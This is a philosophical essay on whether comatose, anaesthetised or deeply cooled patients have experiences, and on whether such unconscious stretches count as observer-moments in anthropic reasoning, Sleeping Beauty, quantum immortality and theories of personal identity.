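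A patient may also fail a command-following test because she is deaf, her injury has destroyed her understanding of language, or she is asleep. She could still have vivid experiences in any of these cases. A measure that doesn't depend on language, such as the perturbational complexity index (PCI), can help here.

How much a test result should change a doctor's mind depends on the test's false-positive rate and on how often it detects people who can follow commands. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 30% chance that an unresponsive patient can follow commands, and the test detects 38% of patients who can, as in Bodien's study. The table shows how confident the doctor should be after each result.

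| False-positive rate | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 87% | 21% |
| 5% | 77% | 22% |
| 23% | 41% | 26% |

A negative result barely changes the probability that the patient is conscious, whichever test the doctor uses. A positive result can be strong evidence of consciousness or almost none. The 38% figure is only a rough estimate of the share of conscious patients a test detects, because that share differs between tests and patients who can move may differ from those who can't.

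### What a positive result reveals

A pass on Owen's test that researchers can repeat is good evidence of experience, much better than a response to a tone. To pass, a patient has to hear the instruction, understand it, keep it in mind for half a minute, produce the right kind of imagery and stop when told. Some of this may be possible without consciousness, since the brains of sleeping people can sort words and prepare the matching button press. But those sleepers had practised the task for several minutes while awake, and each response was over in seconds. Owen's patient followed an instruction that nobody had given her before her injury and kept it up for 30 seconds at a time, which nobody has shown that people can do unconsciously.

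Passing such a test is evidence about only a small part of a patient's experience. If the woman in a coma passed, we would know that she had understood a sentence and had probably pictured a tennis court or a swing of the arm. We wouldn't know whether she saw the ceiling, felt the tube in her throat, remembered the accident or knew how long she had been there, or what, if anything, she experienced between tests. Even the imagery is uncertain in EEG tests, because an analysis that can't distinguish left from right may be detecting only that she was trying.

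Asking unresponsive patients questions during brain scans can reveal a little of what they experience. In 2012, Owen's team asked Scott Routley, a Canadian man who had been unresponsive for over a decade, whether he was in pain, and his brain activity indicated that he wasn't. Each answer takes minutes of scanning and the patient's full attention, and patients can answer only yes or no to the questions that someone thinks to ask.

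Families also ask whether unresponsive patients can feel pain, which Hawkins (2026), a doctor who cares for such patients, discusses in *Can she hear me?*. In 1994 an American task force stated that patients in a persistent vegetative state can't feel pain because they lack the cortical capacity for it. Hawkins thinks this was too confident, partly because doctors so often misdiagnose these patients and partly because there is no agreement on which brain structures pain requires. Some neuroscientists think that areas beneath the cortex are enough for pain and for feelings such as fear. Hawkins therefore wants doctors to consider pain relief for all these patients, including those who fail every test, while weighing it against the need to keep them alert.

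Hawkins also worries about suffering that isn't physical. The Norwegian philosopher Peter Wessel Zapffe thought that people cope with the burden of being conscious by distracting themselves and suppressing troubling thoughts, and Hawkins says that unresponsive patients can't do either. But a patient who can imagine playing tennis when asked can presumably imagine it when nobody asks, and daydreaming is a form of distraction. It is a real possibility that she dwells on her situation, but passing a command test doesn't show that she does, or rule out that she is calm.

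Hawkins's argument sometimes shifts between two meanings of "experience". Hawkins holds that feelings like pain and fear can be real for a patient even if she isn't consciously aware of them. Bodily reactions to injury can occur without awareness, and a grimace may be one of them. But a pain that doesn't feel like anything to anyone isn't phenomenal content, and it is hard to see why it would be suffering. The stronger argument is that nobody can rule out felt pain in these patients, and that giving pain relief is a small burden compared with the harm of leaving real pain untreated.

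Hawkins applies the same reasoning to consciousness in general, drawing on the philosopher Matthew Braddock. If doctors aren't sure whether a patient is conscious, they should treat her as though she is, because denying personhood to a conscious patient is worse than granting it to an unconscious one. This is a reason for doctors to speak to the woman and explain what they are doing, but it isn't evidence that she has any experience.

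### When the EEG goes flat

The suppressed EEGs in Gorenshtein's comatose patients mostly indicated a poor prognosis. Their brains had gone without oxygen, and many cells had died or were dying. Surgeons sometimes deliberately flatten a patient's EEG even further, and most of those patients recover.

To repair the aorta where it arches over the heart, a surgeon may have to stop the patient's circulation. At normal temperature this would damage the brain within minutes, so the team first uses a heart–lung machine to cool the blood, which slows the brain's use of oxygen. As the brain gets colder, the EEG slows, breaks into bursts with silence between them and finally goes flat. In a series of 109 patients that Mark Stecker and colleagues published in 2001, the EEG went flat at an average of about 18°C, measured at the back of the nose. The surgeon then has perhaps half an hour to work before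 the team restores circulation and warms the patient.

Patients wake up knowing their names, their families and their trades. David Reich and colleagues did find in 1999 that older patients whose circulation had stopped for 25 minutes or longer did worse on tests of memory and fine movement. But these patients lose a little of their ability to remember, nothing like a lifetime's memories. In the 1950s, physiologists had already found that rats could still run mazes they had learned before being cooled until their hearts stopped and then revived.

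Long-term memories therefore can't depend on continuous activity. They must be stored in something that survives the cold, most likely the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections. If cold silences all 20 units of the imaginary network, its activity has only one possible state and holds 0 bits. But each unit could connect to each of the other 19, which makes 380 possible connections. If each connection is either present or absent, the wiring can hold up to 380 bits, and the cold erases none of them. Information that exists only as activity, such as a phone number someone is repeating to herself, would be lost.

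Patients who are deeply cooled and have their blood flow stopped don't quite prove that experience ends when brain activity does, because they are under a general anaesthetic before the cooling starts and would probably report nothing anyway. A flat scalp EEG also doesn't guarantee that the whole brain is inactive. In 2013 Daniel Kroeger, Florin Amzica and colleagues gave cats enough anaesthetic to flatten the EEG, then deepened it further and recorded new waves that began in the hippocampus. Deep cold with no blood flow is a harsher condition, and it is hard to see what could support experience there, but this is an inference from physiology rather than from anyone's report.

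According to integrated information theory (IIT), a quiet cortex can support an experience only if its cells could still fire. At 18°C they can't, so the theory implies that there is no experience. A computationalist would reach the same conclusion, because the cold brain is like a switched-off computer with its files intact, in that the program is still there but nothing is running it.

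## Do unconscious stretches of a life contain observer-moments?

When surgeons cool a patient to 18°C and stop her circulation for half an hour, she is alive but probably experiences nothing. If observer-moments are experiences, that half hour contains none, but if they are slices of an observer's time and she is still an observer, it contains as many as any other half hour. One could also count her unconscious moments but give them less weight than waking ones.

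Whether unconscious stretches count as containing observer-moments affects what people should believe, because conclusions drawn from the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption (SSSA) depend on which moments the reference class includes.

### A life with a coma in it

Suppose that the woman in bed is the only observer who ever exists, and that two theories about her future are equally likely. If T1 is true, she has 100 waking moments and then dies. If T2 is true, she has the same 100 waking moments and then 300 more in a coma. She finds herself awake and asks how likely T1 is now. If the comatose moments belong to her reference class, the calculation goes like this:

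1. If T1 is true, all 100 moments are waking ones, so a random draw is certain to be a waking moment.
2. If T2 is true, 100 of the 400 moments are waking ones, so the chance of drawing a waking moment is 1/4.
3. Each theory started at 1/2, so she compares 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 for T1 with 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 for T2.
4. T1's share of the total is 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/8) = 4/5.

If the comatose moments are not in the class, a draw is certain to be a waking moment on both theories, and the probability of T1 stays at 1/2. If each comatose moment has a weight *w*, the probability of T1 is (100 + 300*w*) ÷ (200 + 300*w*). Setting *w* to 0 leaves the coma out, and setting it to 1 counts the coma in full.

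| Weight of a comatose moment | Probability of T1 |
|---|---|
| 0 (excluded) | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1 (counted in full) | 0.80 |

Giving a comatose moment a weight of 0.1 is different from being 10% confident that it is conscious. Suppose the woman counts only conscious moments, and thinks there is a 10% chance that she would be conscious throughout the coma and a 90% chance that she would never be. The chance of drawing a waking moment on T2 is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.925, and the probability of T1 rises only to 0.52. A weight of 0.1 gives the same answer as being sure that one comatose moment in ten is conscious. About one in five patients who seemed unaware could follow commands in a scanner or on EEG, but this finding is hard to turn into a weight because it concerns how many patients are aware, not what share of any one patient's moments are conscious.

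### Is being awake evidence against a future coma?

If 4/5 is the right answer, the woman can learn something about her medical future by noticing that she is awake. After her death, a clerk who opened her complete hospital record at a random moment and read only that she was awake would be right to answer 4/5, because the clerk could have opened it at the coma. But the woman could never have found herself in a coma. On either theory, she can wonder about her future only during her 100 waking moments.

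Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, draws a similar distinction with wolves. Suppose a forest contains either a pack of 5 or a pack of 10, with equal probability, and somebody will show you a wolf either way. Seeing it gives you no evidence about the pack's size. If instead both packs live in the forest and you spot a wolf at random, the chance that it comes from the larger pack is 2/3. The woman's position seems closer to the first case, since she is certain to be awake to ask under both T1 and T2.

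A betting argument supports the same conclusion. Bostrom defends the SSSA by imagining observers who are asked to bet every five minutes on which room they are in, and working out the odds at which they break even on average. If the woman is offered a bet at each of her waking moments and is 4/5 confident of T1, she will think it fair to risk £4 to win £1 on T1. But T1 and T2 are equally likely and she makes 100 bets under either, so on average she loses £1.50 per bet. She breaks even only if she treats the theories as equally likely. This doesn't quite settle the matter, because philosophers disagree about whether fair betting odds always match what a person should believe.

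Even if comatose moments count in full, a result like 4/5 would be rare for a real patient, because the patient is not the only observer. Suppose the reference class also contains a million moments belonging to other people, the same on both theories. The chance of drawing one of the patient's waking moments is then 100 in 1,000,100 on T1 and 100 in 1,000,400 on T2, and the probability of T1 rises only from 0.5 to about 0.5001. Being awake is strong evidence only against theories about a large part of the class, such as one on which most people who ever live spend most of their time unconscious.

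The reasoning then resembles the doomsday argument, which infers from our early place in history that humanity probably won't last long. *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the next chapter of Bostrom's book, points out that the doomsday argument works only if our reference class includes people in the distant future, who may think very differently from us. Bostrom calls this a very strong assumption. Including comatose people requires a stronger one, because they differ even more from someone wondering about her future.

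### Moments that can't ask the question

Bostrom doesn't discuss unconscious moments directly, but he leaves them out of his examples. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, wake her on Monday, tell her later that day that it is Monday, and put her to sleep again. Then they toss a fair coin. If it lands tails, they wake her again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. When Beauty wakes without knowing the day, how confident should she be that the coin lands heads?

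If Beauty is the only observer and her reference class contains only moments at which she has just woken up, Bostrom's answer is 1/2. If the class contains all her moments, his answer is 2/5. He gets this by counting one moment for each period of being awake. There are three such moments on heads, one of them just after waking, and four on tails, two of them just after waking:

(1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 2/4) = 2/5

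This count leaves out the two nights. If each night added one observer-moment, the fractions would be 1/5 and 2/6, and the answer would be 3/8. Adding more moments for each night would bring the answer closer to 1/3. So Beauty's confidence about the coin depends partly on whether her sleep contains observer-moments.

Bostrom's explanation of why drivers often seem to be in the slow lane makes a similar assumption. Slow lanes hold more drivers than fast ones, so a randomly chosen moment of driving is more likely to be spent in a slow lane. He adds that the explanation would fail if drivers in slow lanes got so bored that "their brains stopped working". He was joking, but he took it for granted that a moment when a driver's brain has stopped working isn't in the reference class of someone wondering about lanes.

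One argument for excluding unconscious moments starts from a tentative suggestion in *Observation Selection Theory* that people might choose the rule they expect to be right in the largest share of the moments when someone applies it. A comatose patient applies no rule, so her moments don't count for or against one. This seems to me the best argument for exclusion, since it doesn't require a theory of consciousness.

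Counting observer-moments requires deciding which moments can apply a rule of anthropic reasoning. In *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, Tomasik asks whether an observer has to be thinking about their own existence, or whether thinking about this evening's plans is enough. If only people who are thinking about their own existence count, most of waking life is excluded, including an hour spent absorbed in a book. If people who could think about it also count, that hour is included, but it is unclear whether to count a light sleeper who would think about it if someone shook her awake.

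Being able to ask is also different from being conscious. A person with bare awareness and no thoughts may be conscious but unable to ask anything. A program might calculate odds about its own situation without having any experience, and the argument from rules gives no reason to exclude it. Someone who wants to count conscious moments because they are conscious needs a further argument. Burock presses this point using a story that often motivates the SSSA, in which 3 people receive emeralds in one century and 5,000 in a later one, so that someone with an emerald should be 5000/5003 confident of living in the later century. He replaces the people with green balls from two groups of the same sizes and gets the same answer. In his view, people who use such reasoning must either say what makes observers metaphysically special or admit that they have no reason to favour one physical pattern over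 another.

### How small can the reference class be?

If the woman may exclude comatose moments because they are so unlike her own, she might also exclude every moment that isn't just like hers. Bostrom calls the result the minimal reference class, which contains only the moments subjectively indistinguishable from one's own. It is simple and not arbitrary, but he shows that using it would make much of cosmology impossible.

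This would make much of cosmology impossible, because a big enough universe contains freak observers, such as brains formed by random fluctuations or people with a rare illusion. Suppose the temperature of the cosmic background radiation is 2.7 kelvin according to theory T1 and 3.1 kelvin according to T2. Some freak observer reads 2.7 even if T2 is true, so astronomers who measure 2.7 would have no reason to favour T1. Bostrom concludes that a reference class has to include some people who observe something different.

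The class needs to be only slightly wider. Suppose it includes people who read 2.6, 2.7 or 2.8 and are otherwise just like the astronomers. If T1 is true, most of them have read the temperature correctly, so perhaps 98% read 2.7. If T2 is true, all of them are mistaken, and their mistakes are probably spread evenly, so about a third read 2.7. Starting from equal odds, a reading of 2.7 raises the probability of T1 to 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.33), or about 75%. Bostrom says the real effect would be much stronger, because freak observers would differ from normal ones in many other ways too.

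The freak-observer argument therefore requires the woman to count people whose experiences differ a little from hers, but it gives her no reason to count someone in a coma. Bostrom also argues against using the widest class, which contains every observer-moment. In one of his stories, Adam and Eve know that if Eve conceives a child, they will have billions of descendants. If their class includes all those people, Adam and Eve would be among the first of billions, so they should be almost certain that she won't conceive. Bostrom says that anyone who finds this absurd can avoid the conclusion by using a narrower class. The woman reasons the same way when she infers from being awake that she will probably never be in a coma.

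Between these limits, Bostrom suspects that the choice of reference class remains partly subjective, like the choice of how probable a theory is before seeing any evidence. He therefore suggests judging an argument by how well its conclusion holds up when the reference class changes. The conclusion that we aren't freak observers holds for almost any reasonable class. The conclusion that being awake is evidence against being in a coma fails if the class excludes comatose people, so the argument for it is weak by this standard.

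### Giving some moments less weight

Consciousness may fade gradually, but a reference class that simply includes or excludes moments has a sharp boundary. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, objects that on the ordinary SSSA, a being's moments jump from no weight to full weight as soon as it has the slightest consciousness. Pereira proposes weighting each observer-moment by its amount of consciousness, so that the weight rises smoothly from zero. A person's moments would then count for gradually less as she falls asleep and gradually more as she comes out of a coma.

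Pereira weights moments mainly because other animals vastly outnumber people. If there are 1,000 mouse moments for every human one and all count equally, a random draw will almost certainly be a mouse moment, which makes us very unusual. If each mouse moment has a thousandth of the weight of a human one, the two are equally likely. Pereira compares this to the Earth's surface, where a random point is more likely to be in water than on land, although there are more countries than oceans.

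Nobody has a scale for these weights. Pereira suggests phi, the measure in integrated information theory (IIT), but nobody can yet calculate phi for a brain. Bostrom suggests clarity, intensity, focus and the amount of information a moment contains, which don't always go together. A meditator's state in deep absorption may be very clear but contain almost no information, while a dream can be full of detail and very confused.

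The weights also affect what we should expect to find, and it is easy to choose them to get the result one wants. Pereira assumes that humans are typical and needs weights that make them so, but admits that it is an open question whether human minds have enough consciousness to outweigh all the animals. Pereira then argues that hugely intelligent machines, if they are conscious, will probably never dominate the future, because if they did, a typical draw would be one of them. This argument has the same form as the woman's inference about her coma and is open to the same objection, that the result depends on what one chooses to count and how much weight one gives it.

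Bostrom saw a similar difficulty. If clearer moments have more weight, you should expect to be an unusually clear thinker. He wondered whether someone who spends a lot of time thinking about such problems could take that as private evidence for the weighting. I am reluctant to, because people who think unclearly often believe they are thinking clearly.

### A test with nobody to take it

Levy sorts psychological observer-moments by subjective tests. A comatose patient, like a dreamless sleeper, performs none of these tests, so her coma contains either no such moments or just one. The choice barely affects the answer to the woman's question about T1. If the coma adds no moments, the probability of T1 stays at 1/2. If it adds one, T2 has 101 moments instead of 100, and the probability of T1 rises to 101/201, or about 0.502.

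The single-moment answer has the stranger consequence that everyone who has ever been in a dreamless sleep or a coma without experience would share one psychological moment. If two states belong together whenever no test tells them apart, then comatose states of different patients also belong together. It seems better to say that there is no such moment, since these states meet the criterion only because nobody took a test.

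The patients would be indistinguishable under Tomasik's definition even if one brain stores an address in Oslo and another an address in Lima. He calls two agents indistinguishable if neither can recognise the difference in a way that affects what it does next. Suppose that Bob and Joe are having the same experience, except that a yellow duck is in the corner of Bob's eye. Cells in Bob's V1 respond to it, but his higher thoughts never register it, so Tomasik would call the two men indistinguishable at that moment. He also allows for an agent that has the information to tell itself apart from another but lacks the time to work it out. Similarly, a comatose patient's address is in her brain, but she can't use it. The patient who answered questions about his family by imagining tennis or his house could use such information, so he had psychological moments although he couldn't move.

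Contentless awareness is harder to classify, because someone is there to have it. If some sleepers really are aware of nothing but being present, they have no obvious way to tell one such moment from another, and may have no way to tell their own from somebody else's. The woman in N2 sleep at 2 a.m. and a monk in another country who has practised "witnessing sleep" for decades would then have the same psychological observer-moment. On Bostrom's view (Duplication), there would still be two experiences, one in each brain, whereas on Zuboff's view there would be one.

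Actual cases may be less extreme, since people who describe such states often mention a mood or a sense of place. The woman could distinguish her moment from the monk's by remembering her name, but the thought of her name would give the moment content. Tomasik came to think that you should regard yourself as all of your indistinguishable copies at once. On this view, a person in a contentless state would, while it lasts, be everyone who is in that state.

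The example with T1 and T2 shows how far the ways of counting diverge. Suppose now that the 300 extra moments on T2 are either a coma without any experience or a long period of contentless awareness in which the woman can't ask questions. If she can tell her 100 waking moments apart, the probability of T1 once she finds herself awake is as follows:

| What she counts | Extra moments are a coma without experience | Extra moments are contentless awareness |
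|---|---|---|
| Every moment of her life | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Conscious moments | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Moments that can ask the question | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Conscious moments, weighted by information | 0.50 | close to 0.50 |
| Conscious moments, weighted by clarity | 0.50 | up to 0.80 |
| Psychological moments | 0.50 | 0.502 |

Almost everyone who doesn't count every living moment as an observer-moment agrees that a coma contains none. They disagree about contentless awareness, where the answer depends on whether consciousness matters in itself or only because conscious people can usually reason.

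### Branches in which nobody is awake

According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of the universe. In a 2001 lecture, the philosopher David Lewis argued that, if this is true, people should expect to live forever in an ever more damaged state, a prospect he found terrifying. *Expecting Immortality* (2007), a blog post, quotes his view that nobody should expect, even slightly, to experience being dead, since being dead isn't an experience. So if some branch always contains a survivor, a person should always expect to survive. Since most survivors of accidents and illnesses are worse off than before, she should also expect her condition to keep getting worse.

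The conclusion depends on which branches a person leaves out when she asks what she will experience. Suppose the woman has a serious car crash. In 89% of branches, by weight, she dies without regaining consciousness. In 10% she loses consciousness and wakes up badly injured, and in 1% she stays awake and is unhurt.

| Branches she leaves out | Expects to wake up injured | Expects to stay awake, unhurt |
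|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
| Those with no further experience | 91% | 9% |
| All those in which she loses consciousness | 0% | 100% |

Lewis's fear comes from leaving out the branches with no further experience. In *Should we fear quantum torment?*, Aranyosi (2012) argued from empirical facts for a much more reassuring conclusion. As Prince (2012) summarises the argument in *QTI and eternal torment*, a post to the everything-list, people lose consciousness before they die, so when unconsciousness could lead to death, one should discard the unconscious branches as well. The person then expects to remain conscious and avoid the injuries that would have knocked her out.

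In the discussion afterward, another member asked why a coma should be any different from deep sleep, since nobody miraculously avoids falling asleep each night. This is a good objection to discarding every unconscious branch. In nearly all branches the woman falls asleep tonight, and in a few she lies awake until morning. If she discarded the branches in which she loses consciousness, she should expect insomnia every night. In fact, after drifting off, she next experiences waking up or a dream. So an unconscious stretch is no reason to discard a branch in which she later wakes up.

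Aranyosi's argument, as Prince presents it, avoids the problem with sleep by discarding unconscious branches only when death could follow. But then it also discards the branches in which the woman wakes up in hospital and remembers the crash. Prince worried for a while that the patient in the hospital bed would have to be a zombie, but dropped the idea. Prince also pointed out that unconsciousness can follow serious physical damage, so people would still expect to decline. I agree, and I think the reassuring conclusion doesn't follow from unconsciousness alone.

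Other philosophers reject the assumption, shared by both arguments, that some branches should be left out. Papineau argues that even if all outcomes happen, nobody has a reason to risk death, because people can reasonably care about all their future branches, including those in which they are dead, just as they can care about what happens to their gardens after they die. O'Brien (2025), in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, replies that there are two different questions. If the woman asks what will happen, every branch counts in proportion to its weight. If she asks where she will find herself, only branches in which she has a successor are relevant, just as someone wondering what home she could give a child would ignore the futures in which she has no child.

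The question of where she will find herself is like the SSSA's, since both presuppose a conscious observer. Unconscious moments therefore have no role in either, but this doesn't make death less likely, and O'Brien accepts that the usual weights are correct for predicting what will happen. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* also considers only idealised cases of instant death. In most real deaths, awareness fades more slowly, and there is time to be in a branch without knowing how it will end. If moments have weights, a person near death would have less and less weight in her successors, with no clear point at which to start leaving branches out.

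### What joins the moments on either side of a gap?

The woman expects to wake up because she regards the person who wakes as herself. Lenart (2019), in *Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty*, argues that Lewis's worry about immortality is really a problem of individuation, of what makes something one individual. Sleep raises the same kind of problem without branching.

In *Forever and Again*, Turchin (2018) defines immortality as every observer-moment of a person at a time *t* being followed by another at *t* + 1. Turchin takes observer-moments to be the shortest periods of subjective experience, each lasting a few hundredths of a second. If *t* is clock time, a single unconscious second violates the definition, and anyone who sleeps without any experience fails to be immortal on the first such night. If *t* only numbers a person's experiences in order, the last moment at night is followed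 by the first in the morning, and a gap of eight hours or eight months makes no difference. Turchin must mean something like the second, but then something other than being next in time has to make the morning's moment belong to the same person.

For John Locke, consciousness of the past joins the conscious periods on either side of a gap. A woman who wakes up is the same person who fell asleep because she can remember reading in bed as something she did. Memory survives even a flat EEG, so it can also link a patient cooled for surgery to her life before the operation. But memories fade. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid imagined an old general who remembers capturing a flag as a young officer but not being flogged as a boy, although the officer remembered the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general isn't the boy. Many philosophers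 now avoid this contradiction by requiring only an overlapping chain of memories. But if a patient woke from a coma with no memories from before it, the chain would break, and most people would still say that the coma had happened to her.

The philosopher Barry Dainton proposes that a person persists as long as her capacity for experience does. In dreamless sleep the woman has no experiences, but her brain could still produce them, and any it produced now and a moment later would belong to one stream of consciousness. On this account she survives the night whether or not she remembers anything. A patient with total amnesia also survives, since she can lose her memories and keep her ability to experience.

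Turchin treats the chain of memories and the chain of experiences as separable. If one person's memories were transplanted into someone else, the two chains could lead to different people. He thinks the chains rejoin every morning, when people wake from a strange dream and remember who they are. He also thinks that general anaesthesia is a problem for the view that identity requires an unbroken causal chain of conscious states. If brain activity almost stops, that view seems to imply that the person has died and someone else has woken up. Dainton's account avoids this as long as the anaesthetic suppresses the capacity for consciousness without destroying it.

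These theories also affect whether the gap contains observer-moments. If a person exists for as long as her capacity for experience does, the woman in dreamless sleep still exists, and each brief slice of her is an observer-moment by Bostrom's definition. At 11 p.m. she may still leave her 2 a.m. observer-moments out of her reference class, because whether they exist is a separate question from whether she should reason as if her current moment could have been one of them. A patient whose cortex is beyond repair has probably lost the capacity for experience, so on this account her living body may contain no observer to divide into moments. If only conscious states and the memories linking them make up a person, it is natural to say that there is no observer during dreamless sleep either, and that the person exists on and off.

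The patient at 18°C is a difficult case for Dainton. A sleeping brain can produce experience if someone shakes the sleeper, but hers can't until the surgical team has warmed it and restored the blood supply. One could say that she still has the capacity for experience because the warming will work. But by that reasoning, nearly any damage would leave the capacity intact if a future doctor could repair it, and it would be hard to say when anyone had lost it.
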